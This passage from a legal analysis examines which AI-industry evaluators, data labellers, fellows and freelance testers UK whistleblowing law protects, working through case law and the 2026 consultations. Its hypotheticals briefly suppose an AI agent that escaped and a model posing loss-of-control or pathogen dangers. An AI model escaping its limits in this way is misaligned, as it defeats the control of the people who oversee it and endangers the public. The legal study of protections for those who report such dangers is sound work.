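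The employment tribunal struck out her claim because it thought the trust had set only a minority of her terms. Mrs Justice Simler, then President of the EAT, held that this was the wrong comparison. The Act compares the individual's influence over the terms with other people's, and does not ask whether the agency or the client had more. Both can have substantially determined them. She sent the case to a new tribunal and set out questions for such cases, which amount to the following:

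1. For whom did the individual work?
2. Was he already an employee or limb (b) worker of the organisation he is suing? If so, he doesn't need section 43K against it.
3. If not, did a third party introduce or supply him?
4. Did he determine his own terms? If so, paragraph (a) does not cover him.
5. If he didn't, did the client, the supplier or both substantially determine them? The tribunal starts with the contracts and checks how they worked in practice.

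The Court of Appeal approved this approach in *Day v Health Education England & Ors* (2017). Dr Day was training in intensive care and anaesthetics at a London hospital when he raised concerns about staffing and patient safety. The hospital trust employed him, but Health Education England (HEE) was responsible for his training and had placed him there. He alleged that HEE had retaliated against him.

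HEE relied on the opening words of section 43K, which extend protection to an individual "who is not a worker as defined by section 230(3)". Day was already a worker because the trust employed him, so HEE argued that the extension could not apply to him. Lord Justice Elias rejected this literal reading, which would deprive an agency worker of protection just because she also had an evening job in a restaurant. He read the section as if it included the words "as against a given respondent". Day could therefore be HEE's worker while employed by the trust, although a tribunal still had to decide whether HEE had substantially determined his terms.

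Elias LJ also said that paragraph (a) does not cover an individual who substantially determined his own terms, even if the client or agency substantially determined them too. This could matter more to AI specialists than to junior doctors. Simler J had described the question as a comparison, which might help a tester who negotiated his fee but accepted all the other terms. Neither court had to choose between these approaches, because neither claimant had set their own terms.

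### Working through a personal company

Contractors in technology often work through their own companies. A developer might argue that section 43K does not protect them because it covers an "individual" and the agency supplied a company. The EAT rejected a similar argument in the case of Mr Croke, a consultant engineer. His company, Amerstar, contracted through an agency to provide work for the engineering business Hydro (Bdaily, *Agency workers blow the whistle*, 2007).

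The closest case to the shortened testing is *Keppel Seghers UK Ltd v Mr M Hinds* (2014). Hinds was a health and safety adviser on construction sites. His industry expected consultants to work through companies, so he set one up and was its only shareholder, director and employee. An agency put him forward to Keppel Seghers, which was building an energy recovery facility. Keppel Seghers interviewed him in person but had no contract with him.

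Keppel Seghers argued that Hinds controlled his own terms because he was the director of the company that employed him. It also pointed to contracts saying he would not be under its supervision or control. The employment tribunal looked at what happened in practice. Keppel Seghers had written the specification for the job, had to approve changes to his hours, and required him to report to one of its managers. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding that he was a worker and that Keppel Seghers was his employer. It didn't matter that he often worked alone, since many professionals do.

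The right to send a substitute was also less of an obstacle than it would be under limb (b). The agency's contract with Hinds's company allowed a substitute, but its contract with Keppel Seghers named Hinds. The judge thought there was some force in the argument that even a genuine right of substitution need not exclude someone from paragraph (a), because the test is whether the agency supplied that person, not whether it could have supplied somebody else, but she didn't need to decide the point.

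Part of her reasoning can no longer be relied on. She said that section 43K could apply without any contract between the parties, relying on an EAT decision about a Church of England rector. The following year, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Sharpe v Bishop of Worcester*. Its judgment in *Day* describes *Sharpe* as requiring "a contract of some sort with the putative employer". *McTigue* states the requirement more loosely, as a contract whose terms somebody has determined, and says tribunals may need to consider a contract between the agency and the client.

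### The evaluator in the shortened testing

The difference between those descriptions of *Sharpe* matters to the evaluator who reported the shortened testing, because he has no contract with the developer. If paragraph (a) requires such a contract, he cannot use it against the developer, and neither can many other agency workers.

Elias LJ probably did not mean that. In the same judgment he called agency relationships the main group that the definition covers, and neither side in *Day* had challenged *Sharpe* or asked what it meant for a worker with no direct contract. The evaluator's better argument is that a chain of contracts connects him to the developer and that the test in section 43K is who set the terms in that chain. His case would be easier if he had also signed the developer's own confidentiality agreement. He could then compare it with the nurse's honorary contract in *McTigue*,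 although a confidentiality agreement usually contains much less about how someone is to work.

He must also show that he didn't substantially set his own terms. If the developer interviewed him, fixed his hours and made him report to its safety team, his position would be very similar to Hinds's. If he chose his hours and methods, quoted a daily rate and had the agency pass it on, the developer could rely on Elias LJ's remark. Negotiating only the rate should not defeat his claim, since the Court of Appeal told tribunals to take a "relatively broad brush" approach to all the terms.

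Under an ordinary agency arrangement, the evaluator is probably a worker and the developer is probably his employer for whistleblowing purposes. He still has to show that his message concerned a relevant failure, which is the weaker part of his case. A claimant can establish worker status and still lose. In *Riley v Belmont Green*, an employment tribunal found that Mr Riley was a section 43K worker of a mortgage lender but dismissed his claims of detriment.

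### Who the employer is

Section 43K(2) extends the meaning of "employer" to match the extended meaning of "worker". For an agency worker, the employer is "the person" who substantially determines the terms of their engagement. Elias LJ held in *Day* that this can mean more than one person, because a singular word in a statute normally includes the plural. The agency and the developer can therefore both be employers, even if one had more influence over the terms than the other.

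This affects whom the evaluator can tell as well as whom he can sue. If both are his employers, he can disclose to either under section 43C, and section 43J limits the gagging terms either can impose on him.

An agency worker needs to identify whether the agency or the developer caused the harm. If the developer ends his placement because of his warning and the agency then refuses to find him another, he could claim against each for its own act, provided that each acted because of a protected disclosure. A claim against the agency alone might not cover what the developer's managers did. In *McTigue*, Simler J pointed out that the agency was not liable for the acts of the hospital trust's staff, so the nurse's ability to sue the agency was no reason to deny her a claim against the trust.

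### Data labellers who work from home

People who label data or grade a model's answers may be the first to notice that the model gives dangerous advice. Many work from home for a platform, under terms that allow somebody else to do the tasks. A genuine right to send a substitute can take them outside limb (b) of the definition of "worker", which requires them to do the work personally.

Section 43K(1)(b) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* removes the personal-service requirement for some labellers. The labeller must have a contract with a company for the purposes of its business, and must work somewhere the company does not control or manage. If so, the tribunal applies the limb (b) test as though it covered work done "personally or otherwise". A labeller's home should usually qualify. A company whose platform records every keystroke could dispute this, but the argument would be difficult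 to make because such monitoring suggests control of the work rather than the home.

The rest of the limb (b) test still applies, so paragraph (b) does not cover somebody who runs a labelling business with the platform as a customer. The labeller must also contract as an individual. Paragraph (a) can cover someone who works through a personal company because it depends on who supplied the individual, but paragraph (b) requires an individual who "contracts" with the business, and none of the cases discussed here extends it to contracts made by a personal company.

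Paragraph (b) has no special definition of "employer", so a labeller's employer is ordinarily the business she has a contract with. That may be the platform rather than the AI developer whose model she grades. Under section 43C she can still take her concern to the developer if she reasonably believes the danger relates mainly to its conduct. If the platform then drops her, she can claim against it. To claim against the developer under paragraph (a), she would have to show that the platform had introduced or supplied her to do the developer's work. That would be much harder if the developer had bought 10,000 labelled answers and never knew who wrote them.

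British employment law may not apply at all to labellers and other staff based abroad, though it did apply to the solicitor in *Bates van Winkelhof*, who worked mainly in Tanzania.

### Trainees and research fellows

AI developers and research charities run fellowships that give people a few months' experience of safety research. A fellow with a contract of employment is an employee. A fellow without one may be covered by section 43K(1)(d), which applies to people given training for employment, or work experience as part of a training course or programme. In that case, her employer is whoever provides the experience or training.

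The provision excludes training that an educational establishment provides on its own course. A doctoral student who finds a dangerous flaw while working in her university's laboratory may therefore be unprotected, unless the university also employs her. If her course includes three months at an AI developer, the exclusion should not apply to that placement, because the developer provides the work experience. She would have a claim if the developer ended the placement because of her warning, but probably not if the university marked down her thesis for the same reason.

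An informal visit is less likely to count. Someone who spends a week watching a friend's team gets work experience in the everyday sense, but the visit may not be part of any "training course or programme".

### Speaking up after leaving

AI researchers often speak most freely when they resign, but a company can still hurt them afterwards, for example by giving a bad reference or stopping them from selling their shares. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a whistleblower can claim for detriment that an employer inflicts after the employment has ended.

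The Act can also protect a researcher who gives the warning after she has left, as the EAT held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013). The wording supports this, since section 230(3) includes someone who "worked under" a contract that has ended, and section 43K repeatedly uses the phrase "works or worked". If she emails her old manager a month after leaving to say that a model's safeguards don't work, and the company responds by cancelling her shares, she can therefore claim as a former worker. She would still need to satisfy section 43B, and a belief in a current danger might be harder to justify if her information were a year out of date.

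In *BP v Elstone* (2010), the EAT held that a worker can claim against his current employer for punishing a disclosure he made while working for a previous one. Mr Elstone had passed on safety concerns while working for Petrotechnics, and claimed that BP, for which he later did consultancy work, had stopped giving him work because of those disclosures. The ruling matters in AI because researchers move between a handful of rival developers. If a developer hears from a recruit's former employer that he reported a danger there, and dismisses him for it, the recruit can rely on *Elstone*. A developer that refuses to hire him raises a different problem, because he is then only a job applicant.

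In *The reach of whistleblowing protection and definition of 'worker'*, the barrister England, who acted for the nurse in *McTigue*, groups *Croke*, *Elstone* and *Woodward* as cases that interpret the Act in light of its protective purpose. That approach has limits. In *Day*, Elias LJ said that a training body with no part in setting a trainee's terms can punish the trainee for whistleblowing without breaking this law, however undesirable that may be.

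### What employees can claim that other workers cannot

Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, so the evaluator would have to bring a detriment claim if the developer ended his placement. He could recover his financial losses but could not ask for reinstatement or interim relief.

A contractor whose work is ended after a disclosure may have an easier test to meet than a dismissed employee. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester*, the Court of Appeal held that a detriment claim can succeed if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the employer's decision. An employee claiming automatically unfair dismissal has to show that the disclosure was the main reason for it. Suppose a developer gets rid of an employed researcher and a contractor mostly to save money but partly because both warned about the same model. The contractor could win his detriment claim while the researcher lost her claim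 for automatically unfair dismissal.

An employee whose warning does not qualify under section 43B may still have a claim for ordinary unfair dismissal. Littler's *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed* notes that the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides this protection after six months' employment, with no cap on compensation. If a tribunal decided that the 5% chance in the researcher's loss-of-control warning was not "likely" enough, he could still argue that dismissing him for an honest report to the board was unreasonable. An agency evaluator whose message fell outside section 43B would have no equivalent claim against the developer.

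### The October 2026 proposals

On 14 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on who should count as a worker. It closes on 8 January 2027. *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) proposes putting less weight on whether someone does the work personally and introducing a presumption that people are workers.

Osborne Clarke's *Employment status* explains how the changes might work. A tribunal applying limb (b) would ask whether the individual provides services personally "and/or" is under a significant level of direction or control. A company that closely controlled a contractor could no longer prevent him from being a worker just by giving him a valid right to send a substitute. The business would also have to prove in tribunal proceedings that he was not a worker, but there would be no similar presumption that he was an employee. People who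 genuinely run their own businesses could remain self-employed. The government has not confirmed when the changes would take effect.

The proposals would not affect the researcher in the pathogen test, who is already an employee. They would probably not change the position of the evaluator in the shortened testing either. His difficulty with limb (b) is that he has no contract with the developer, and putting less weight on personal service would not give him one. He would still have to rely on section 43K(1)(a). If the presumption also covered that definition, the developer would have to prove that the evaluator had set his own terms, which would help him if the evidence was evenly balanced. He could not count on this, because the proposals as Osborne Clarke describes them concern the limb (b) test.

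Data labellers would gain more from the presumption, but mainly outside whistleblowing law. Section 43K(1)(b) already protects many home-based workers, even if they have a right to send a substitute. It does not entitle them to the minimum wage or paid holiday, but limb (b) status would. The presumption could still help a labeller who lost her account after reporting a dangerous answer, because the platform holds most of the records showing how it controls her work.

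## People who build or test AI but may not be workers

The tester who reported the escaped agent is a freelancer with several clients. If the company is one of her customers, she is not a worker, and it can drop her for reporting the agent without breaching Part IVA. Other people with close knowledge of AI systems also fall outside the definition of a worker, usually because they have no contract to work for the developer.

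### Who is left out

According to *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, volunteers, non-executive directors and most self-employed people are unlikely to be protected, although each case depends on its facts.

| Person | What is usually missing | What could bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester with her own business | The company is her customer | Working as part of the company's own team |
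| Academic with access to a model | A promise to do work for the developer | A part-time contract with the developer |
| Non-executive director | A contract to do work, if she only holds an office | Terms of appointment that amount to such a contract |
| Charity trustee | A contract | A separate contract, or possibly human rights law |
| Volunteer | A contract | A right to payment for some duties |
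| Job applicant | A contract | Getting the job, or applying to the NHS |

An academic who studies a developer's model agrees to terms of use but doesn't promise to do any work for the developer, so she has no claim if the developer closes her account. She can claim if her university punishes her for reporting a danger, because the university employs her.

A company director holds an office, meaning a position that exists whoever fills it, but she can also have a contract. A non-executive director whose letter of appointment sets her fees and the days she must work could argue that it makes her a limb (b) worker. The researcher who gave the loss-of-control warning is an employee, but if that argument fails, a non-executive director who took up his concern and lost her seat might have no claim, even if his warning qualified.

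Volunteers sometimes have a contract. The law firm Wrigleys mentions a case in which a volunteer with a right to payment for some of his duties was a worker. Someone who spends an unpaid afternoon trying to break a chatbot has no such right. A "bug bounty" pays anyone who finds a flaw, but people who look for flaws only when they choose to haven't undertaken to do any work.

A job applicant can't claim because she has no contract yet. But a worker can claim if her current employer punishes her for something she disclosed to it before she started, as Employment Cases Update's *MacLennan v The British Psychological Society* (2024) notes. Suppose a researcher says at her interview that the developer's model is unsafe. She can claim if the developer hires her and later dismisses her for saying so, but not if it rejects her at the interview.

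### Staff of outside testing organisations

Developers also rely on outside organisations to test their models. An evaluator employed by such an organisation is clearly a worker, but her employer is the organisation, not the developer. Section 47B(1), which Lady Hale quotes in *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), protects a worker from detriment "by his employer". The section also protects her from detriment by the employer's other workers and its agents, but a developer that buys tests from the employer is ordinarily neither.

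The evaluator can make a protected disclosure to the developer, because section 43C lets her raise a concern with the person whose conduct it relates to. But the Act protects her only against her own employer's reaction. If the developer closes her account in response, she has no claim against the developer.

The developer might instead end its contract with the testing organisation. The organisation can't claim as a whistleblower, since only an individual can be a worker. If it then makes the evaluator redundant because the work has gone, she would have to show that her disclosure influenced the decision. The organisation would say it had run out of money.

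Her position is better if the developer asks the organisation to remove her from the project and it agrees, because her own employer has then acted against her. The organisation might say it only wanted to keep a client. She could reply that the client was objecting to her disclosure, so the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the organisation's decision. None of the cases discussed here settles this question.

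Section 43K(1)(a) could protect an evaluator against a developer if her organisation supplied her to the developer as an agency would, for example by placing her in the developer's safety team for six months under the developer's managers. It is unlikely to help if her organisation designs the tests and writes its own report, because she is then working for her organisation. Evaluators who are more independent of a developer therefore tend to have less protection against it, even though independence is the main reason for using outside testers.

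The rule against gagging terms has the same gap. Section 43J applies only to agreements between a worker and her employer, so it does not cover a confidentiality agreement she signs with a developer that isn't her employer. The general law of confidence allows some disclosures in the public interest, but it is harder to predict how a court would apply it.

A testing organisation could ask for a contract term that stops the developer from withdrawing access because of a safety report. This would help if the developer agreed, but the evaluator couldn't enforce the term herself unless the contract gave her that right.

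Section 191 extends Part IVA to Crown employment, so civil servants who test models for the government can claim against their department, unless they work for MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. The section does not make the models' developer their employer.

### The four questions in Gilham

People who do not legally count as workers can argue that excluding them from whistleblowing protection breaches their human rights. Gilham, a district judge in north-west England, complained about insecure courtrooms, a severe workload and administrative failures after the government cut court budgets. She said that other judges and court staff then bullied and ignored her, and that she became ill.

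The Supreme Court held that she was not a worker. She held a statutory office, and the evidence pointed against any intention to create a contract. She was not in Crown employment either, because judges do not work for the Ministry of Justice.

The court then considered two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. Lady Hale asked four questions:

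1. **Do the facts fall within the ambit of a Convention right?** Yes. Punishing someone for a disclosure can interfere with her freedom of expression.
2. **Does the law treat her less favourably than others in an analogous situation?** Yes. Employees and limb (b) workers could bring a tribunal claim for any detriment, and she could not. It was no answer that judges are by definition different from workers, because that confused the difference in treatment with the reason for it.
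3. **Is the reason a listed ground, such as sex or race, or some "other status"?** Yes. An occupational classification can be a status.
4. **Does the difference lack a reasonable justification?** Yes. The ministry had not put forward any legitimate aim for excluding judges, and there was no evidence that the government or Parliament had ever considered them.

Section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to read statutes compatibly with Convention rights where possible, but not in a way that goes "against the grain" of the legislation. The Supreme Court therefore read limb (b) as including judges and sent Gilham's claim back to the employment tribunal.

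### A charity trustee and a job applicant

Nigel MacLennan, President-Elect and a trustee of the British Psychological Society, reported governance failings at the charity to the Charity Commission. According to Civil Society's *Tribunal raises question of whether trustees should be protected as whistleblowers* (2024), the society expelled him in May 2021 after allegations of "persistent bullying", which he denied.

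The employment tribunal held that he was not a worker and that Article 14 did not help him. Outer Temple Chambers explains that in October 2024 the EAT agreed he had no contract, because the charity's governing documents set the terms of the relationship. But the EAT held that the tribunal had looked too narrowly at whether his situation was analogous to a worker's and whether he had a relevant status. Scottish Legal News reported that Judge Tayler said the tribunal seemed to have concentrated almost entirely on his lack of pay. The tribunal had also failed to consider whether it could focus on justification.

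The EAT sent these questions back without deciding whether trustees have protection, but Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EAT decision considers whistleblowing protection for trustees* said that nearly a million trustees might now be covered.

In February 2026 the employment tribunal ruled against MacLennan again. According to Bates Wells' *Charity trustees as whistleblowers*, the tribunal accepted that he had an "other status" but held that he was not in an analogous position to an employee or worker. Lady Hale had thought that question easy in Gilham's case. One employment tribunal's decision does not bind another, so a different trustee could still try the argument, but MacLennan's defeat makes it look much less promising than it did in 2024.

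In April 2025, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument for an external job applicant in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council*. Sullivan had applied unsuccessfully to the council. New Law Journal's *No whistleblowing protection for jobseekers* (2025) reported that she made allegations about a charitable trust, one of whose trustees had been on the interview panel. She also complained about how the council had conducted the interview. The council rejected that complaint and refused to let her appeal. ICLR's *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) records that she claimed detriment for making a protected disclosure.

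According to McCombie and Simpson (2025), the court held that an applicant is not in a materially analogous position to workers or NHS applicants, whom the Act protects. It also held that any difference in treatment was justified. The law firm Hill Dickinson explains that, in any case, the claimant had suffered the alleged detriment as a member of the public who had complained, not as an applicant.

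According to the charity Protect, which intervened to argue for wider protection, *Sullivan* differs from *Gilham* because Parliament had considered job applicants in 2015, while nobody seemed to have thought about judges. Protect says the court would not disturb Parliament's decision on applicants.

Suppose a developer refuses to hire a researcher because he reported a dangerous model at a rival. He would have suffered the detriment as an applicant, so he could avoid one of the reasons Sullivan lost, but the court's other reasons would still defeat his claim. BCLP's *Whistleblowing job applicants discrimination outside employment and liability for HR consultants* notes that the special protection for NHS applicants exists for patient safety. AI can endanger the public too, which is a good argument for changing the law, but a tribunal has to follow *Sullivan*.

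### The freelance tester who reported the escaped agent

The tester's best chance is to show that she is an ordinary limb (b) worker. She presumably has a contract with the company and may have to do the testing herself, so the dispute would be about whether the company is her customer. Having several clients doesn't settle that, as the case of the hair restoration surgeon showed. She has a good argument that she is part of the company's operation if she spends three days a week in its security team, using its equipment and taking instructions from its managers. If she instead advertises to anyone who needs testing, quotes a fixed price and delivers a report, she probably runs a business and the company is her customer. The facts given are closer to the second situation, so her case is arguable but not strong.

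Section 43K adds little protection for her. Paragraph (a) applies only if a third party introduced or supplied her to do the work, and none did. Paragraph (b) could help if she works from home and may send a substitute, but it keeps the exception for customers, so if she fails under limb (b) because the company is her customer, she fails here too.

She could then try the questions from *Gilham*. It shouldn't matter that the company is private, because section 3 of the Human Rights Act governs how tribunals read a statute whoever the parties are. In *MacLennan*, both sides agreed that Convention rights were engaged even though the respondent was a charity. The first question should therefore go in her favour, and so should the third, since self-employment is an occupational classification.

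The second question is harder, and a tribunal could go either way. She can argue that she runs the same tests as the company's employees, learns about the same dangers and can lose income for reporting them. The company would argue that she chooses her clients, sets her own terms and depends on no single customer. Her position looks closer to an employee's than an unpaid trustee's does.

She is likely to lose on justification because Parliament expressly excluded people in business on their own account from limb (b), and kept the exclusion when it wrote section 43K(1)(b) specifically for whistleblowers. The company could also offer a legitimate aim, such as keeping employment claims separate from ordinary disputes between businesses and their suppliers.

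The remedy is also a problem, because a tribunal could help the tester only by disregarding the exception for clients and customers. Lady Hale kept that exception when she described how limb (b) could include office-holders, so *Gilham* gives little support for removing it. A higher court could declare the exclusion incompatible with the Convention, but a declaration would not change the law or give her a claim. Her human rights argument is therefore weak, and she would do better to focus on how she actually works for the company.

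### Arguments over a wider definition

Protect has campaigned for years to extend protection beyond workers, and some MPs support the change. In a Commons debate on 2 July 2025, the employment minister Justin Madders acknowledged calls to include the self-employed, non-executive directors and charity trustees. One MP had pointed to the EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, which requires member states to protect self-employed people, non-executive directors and volunteers.

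The main argument for widening the definition is that a warning can be just as valuable from someone who isn't a worker. If an employee and a freelancer both find that an agent has escaped, the public has the same interest in hearing from either. Developers also have a practical reason to want outsiders to feel safe reporting problems to them. In *Gilham*, Lady Hale thought that protecting judges would make them less likely to feel that they had to "go public" for lack of any other avenue. An outside tester who can't safely complain to the developer may decide that she has little to lose by going to a newspaper.

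The outside evaluator is already a worker, so she needs a wider definition of "employer", not of "worker". Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework* lists a suggestion in the July 2025 review to replace "employer" with "relevant person". If that term included anyone who controls a worker's access to the system she is testing, the evaluator could claim against the developer.

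An opponent could reply that employment tribunals suit only disputes about work. Tribunals are used to deciding why an employer dismissed someone and how much pay she lost, but have less experience of deciding whether a charity's members properly removed a trustee or why a company changed suppliers. A developer that stops using a testing firm may have found a cheaper one, and it might have to defend that choice in a tribunal whenever the firm's last report was critical. People who run businesses can also negotiate their own contracts and spread their risk among several clients.

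This objection is stronger for some groups than for others. Removing a trustee raises questions of charity law that have little to do with employment. An outside evaluator, however, does paid work under an employment contract, and a tribunal would examine the developer's motives much as it examines an employer's. The fear that every disappointed supplier would bring a claim is also weaker if only individuals can do so. Parliament could begin with evaluators and freelance testers and leave trustees to a separate scheme.

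Letting more people bring tribunal claims would give them only the remedy workers have now. Madders called tribunal claims "a slow, costly and complex method of redress" and said that the protections work "effectively retrospectively". He also discussed proposals for an office of the whistleblower, with new criminal sanctions, to protect whistleblowers and enforce standards. Such an office could deal with people who have no employer without a tribunal having to treat them as if they had one.

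### The October 2026 whistleblowing consultation

On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on how the whistleblowing framework in the 1996 Act operates and on options for reform. It closes on 8 January 2027. That description is broad enough to cover the definition of a worker and the tests for a qualifying disclosure, but the official summary does not single out either and does not mention AI.

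In *Charities*, a written answer of 22 May, the minister Kate Dearden (2026) had already confirmed that the protections do not apply to charity trustees and said that the government would welcome responses on the issue. She did not promise to extend the protections to trustees.

Ward-Brennan (2026) writes in *'Moral hazard'* that the stated aim is a framework that supports reports of serious wrongdoing and is simple to understand and use. Someone who tests AI could ask for a clear rule on when a developer counts as an outside evaluator's employer. She could also ask the government to say how probable a danger must be to count as "likely".

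The consultation also proposes that the Serious Fraud Office pay people who report economic crime. It asks who should be eligible, whether to cap rewards, and whether to create offences of making false reports or harassing whistleblowers under the scheme. A freelancer who found that a developer had defrauded its investors might eventually receive a reward, if she met the criteria. The scheme would not help her if she reported a dangerous model and no economic crime was involved.

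The separate consultation on employment status may matter more to the tester in the escaped agent example. If the government introduces its proposed presumption that people are workers, the company would have to prove it was her customer.
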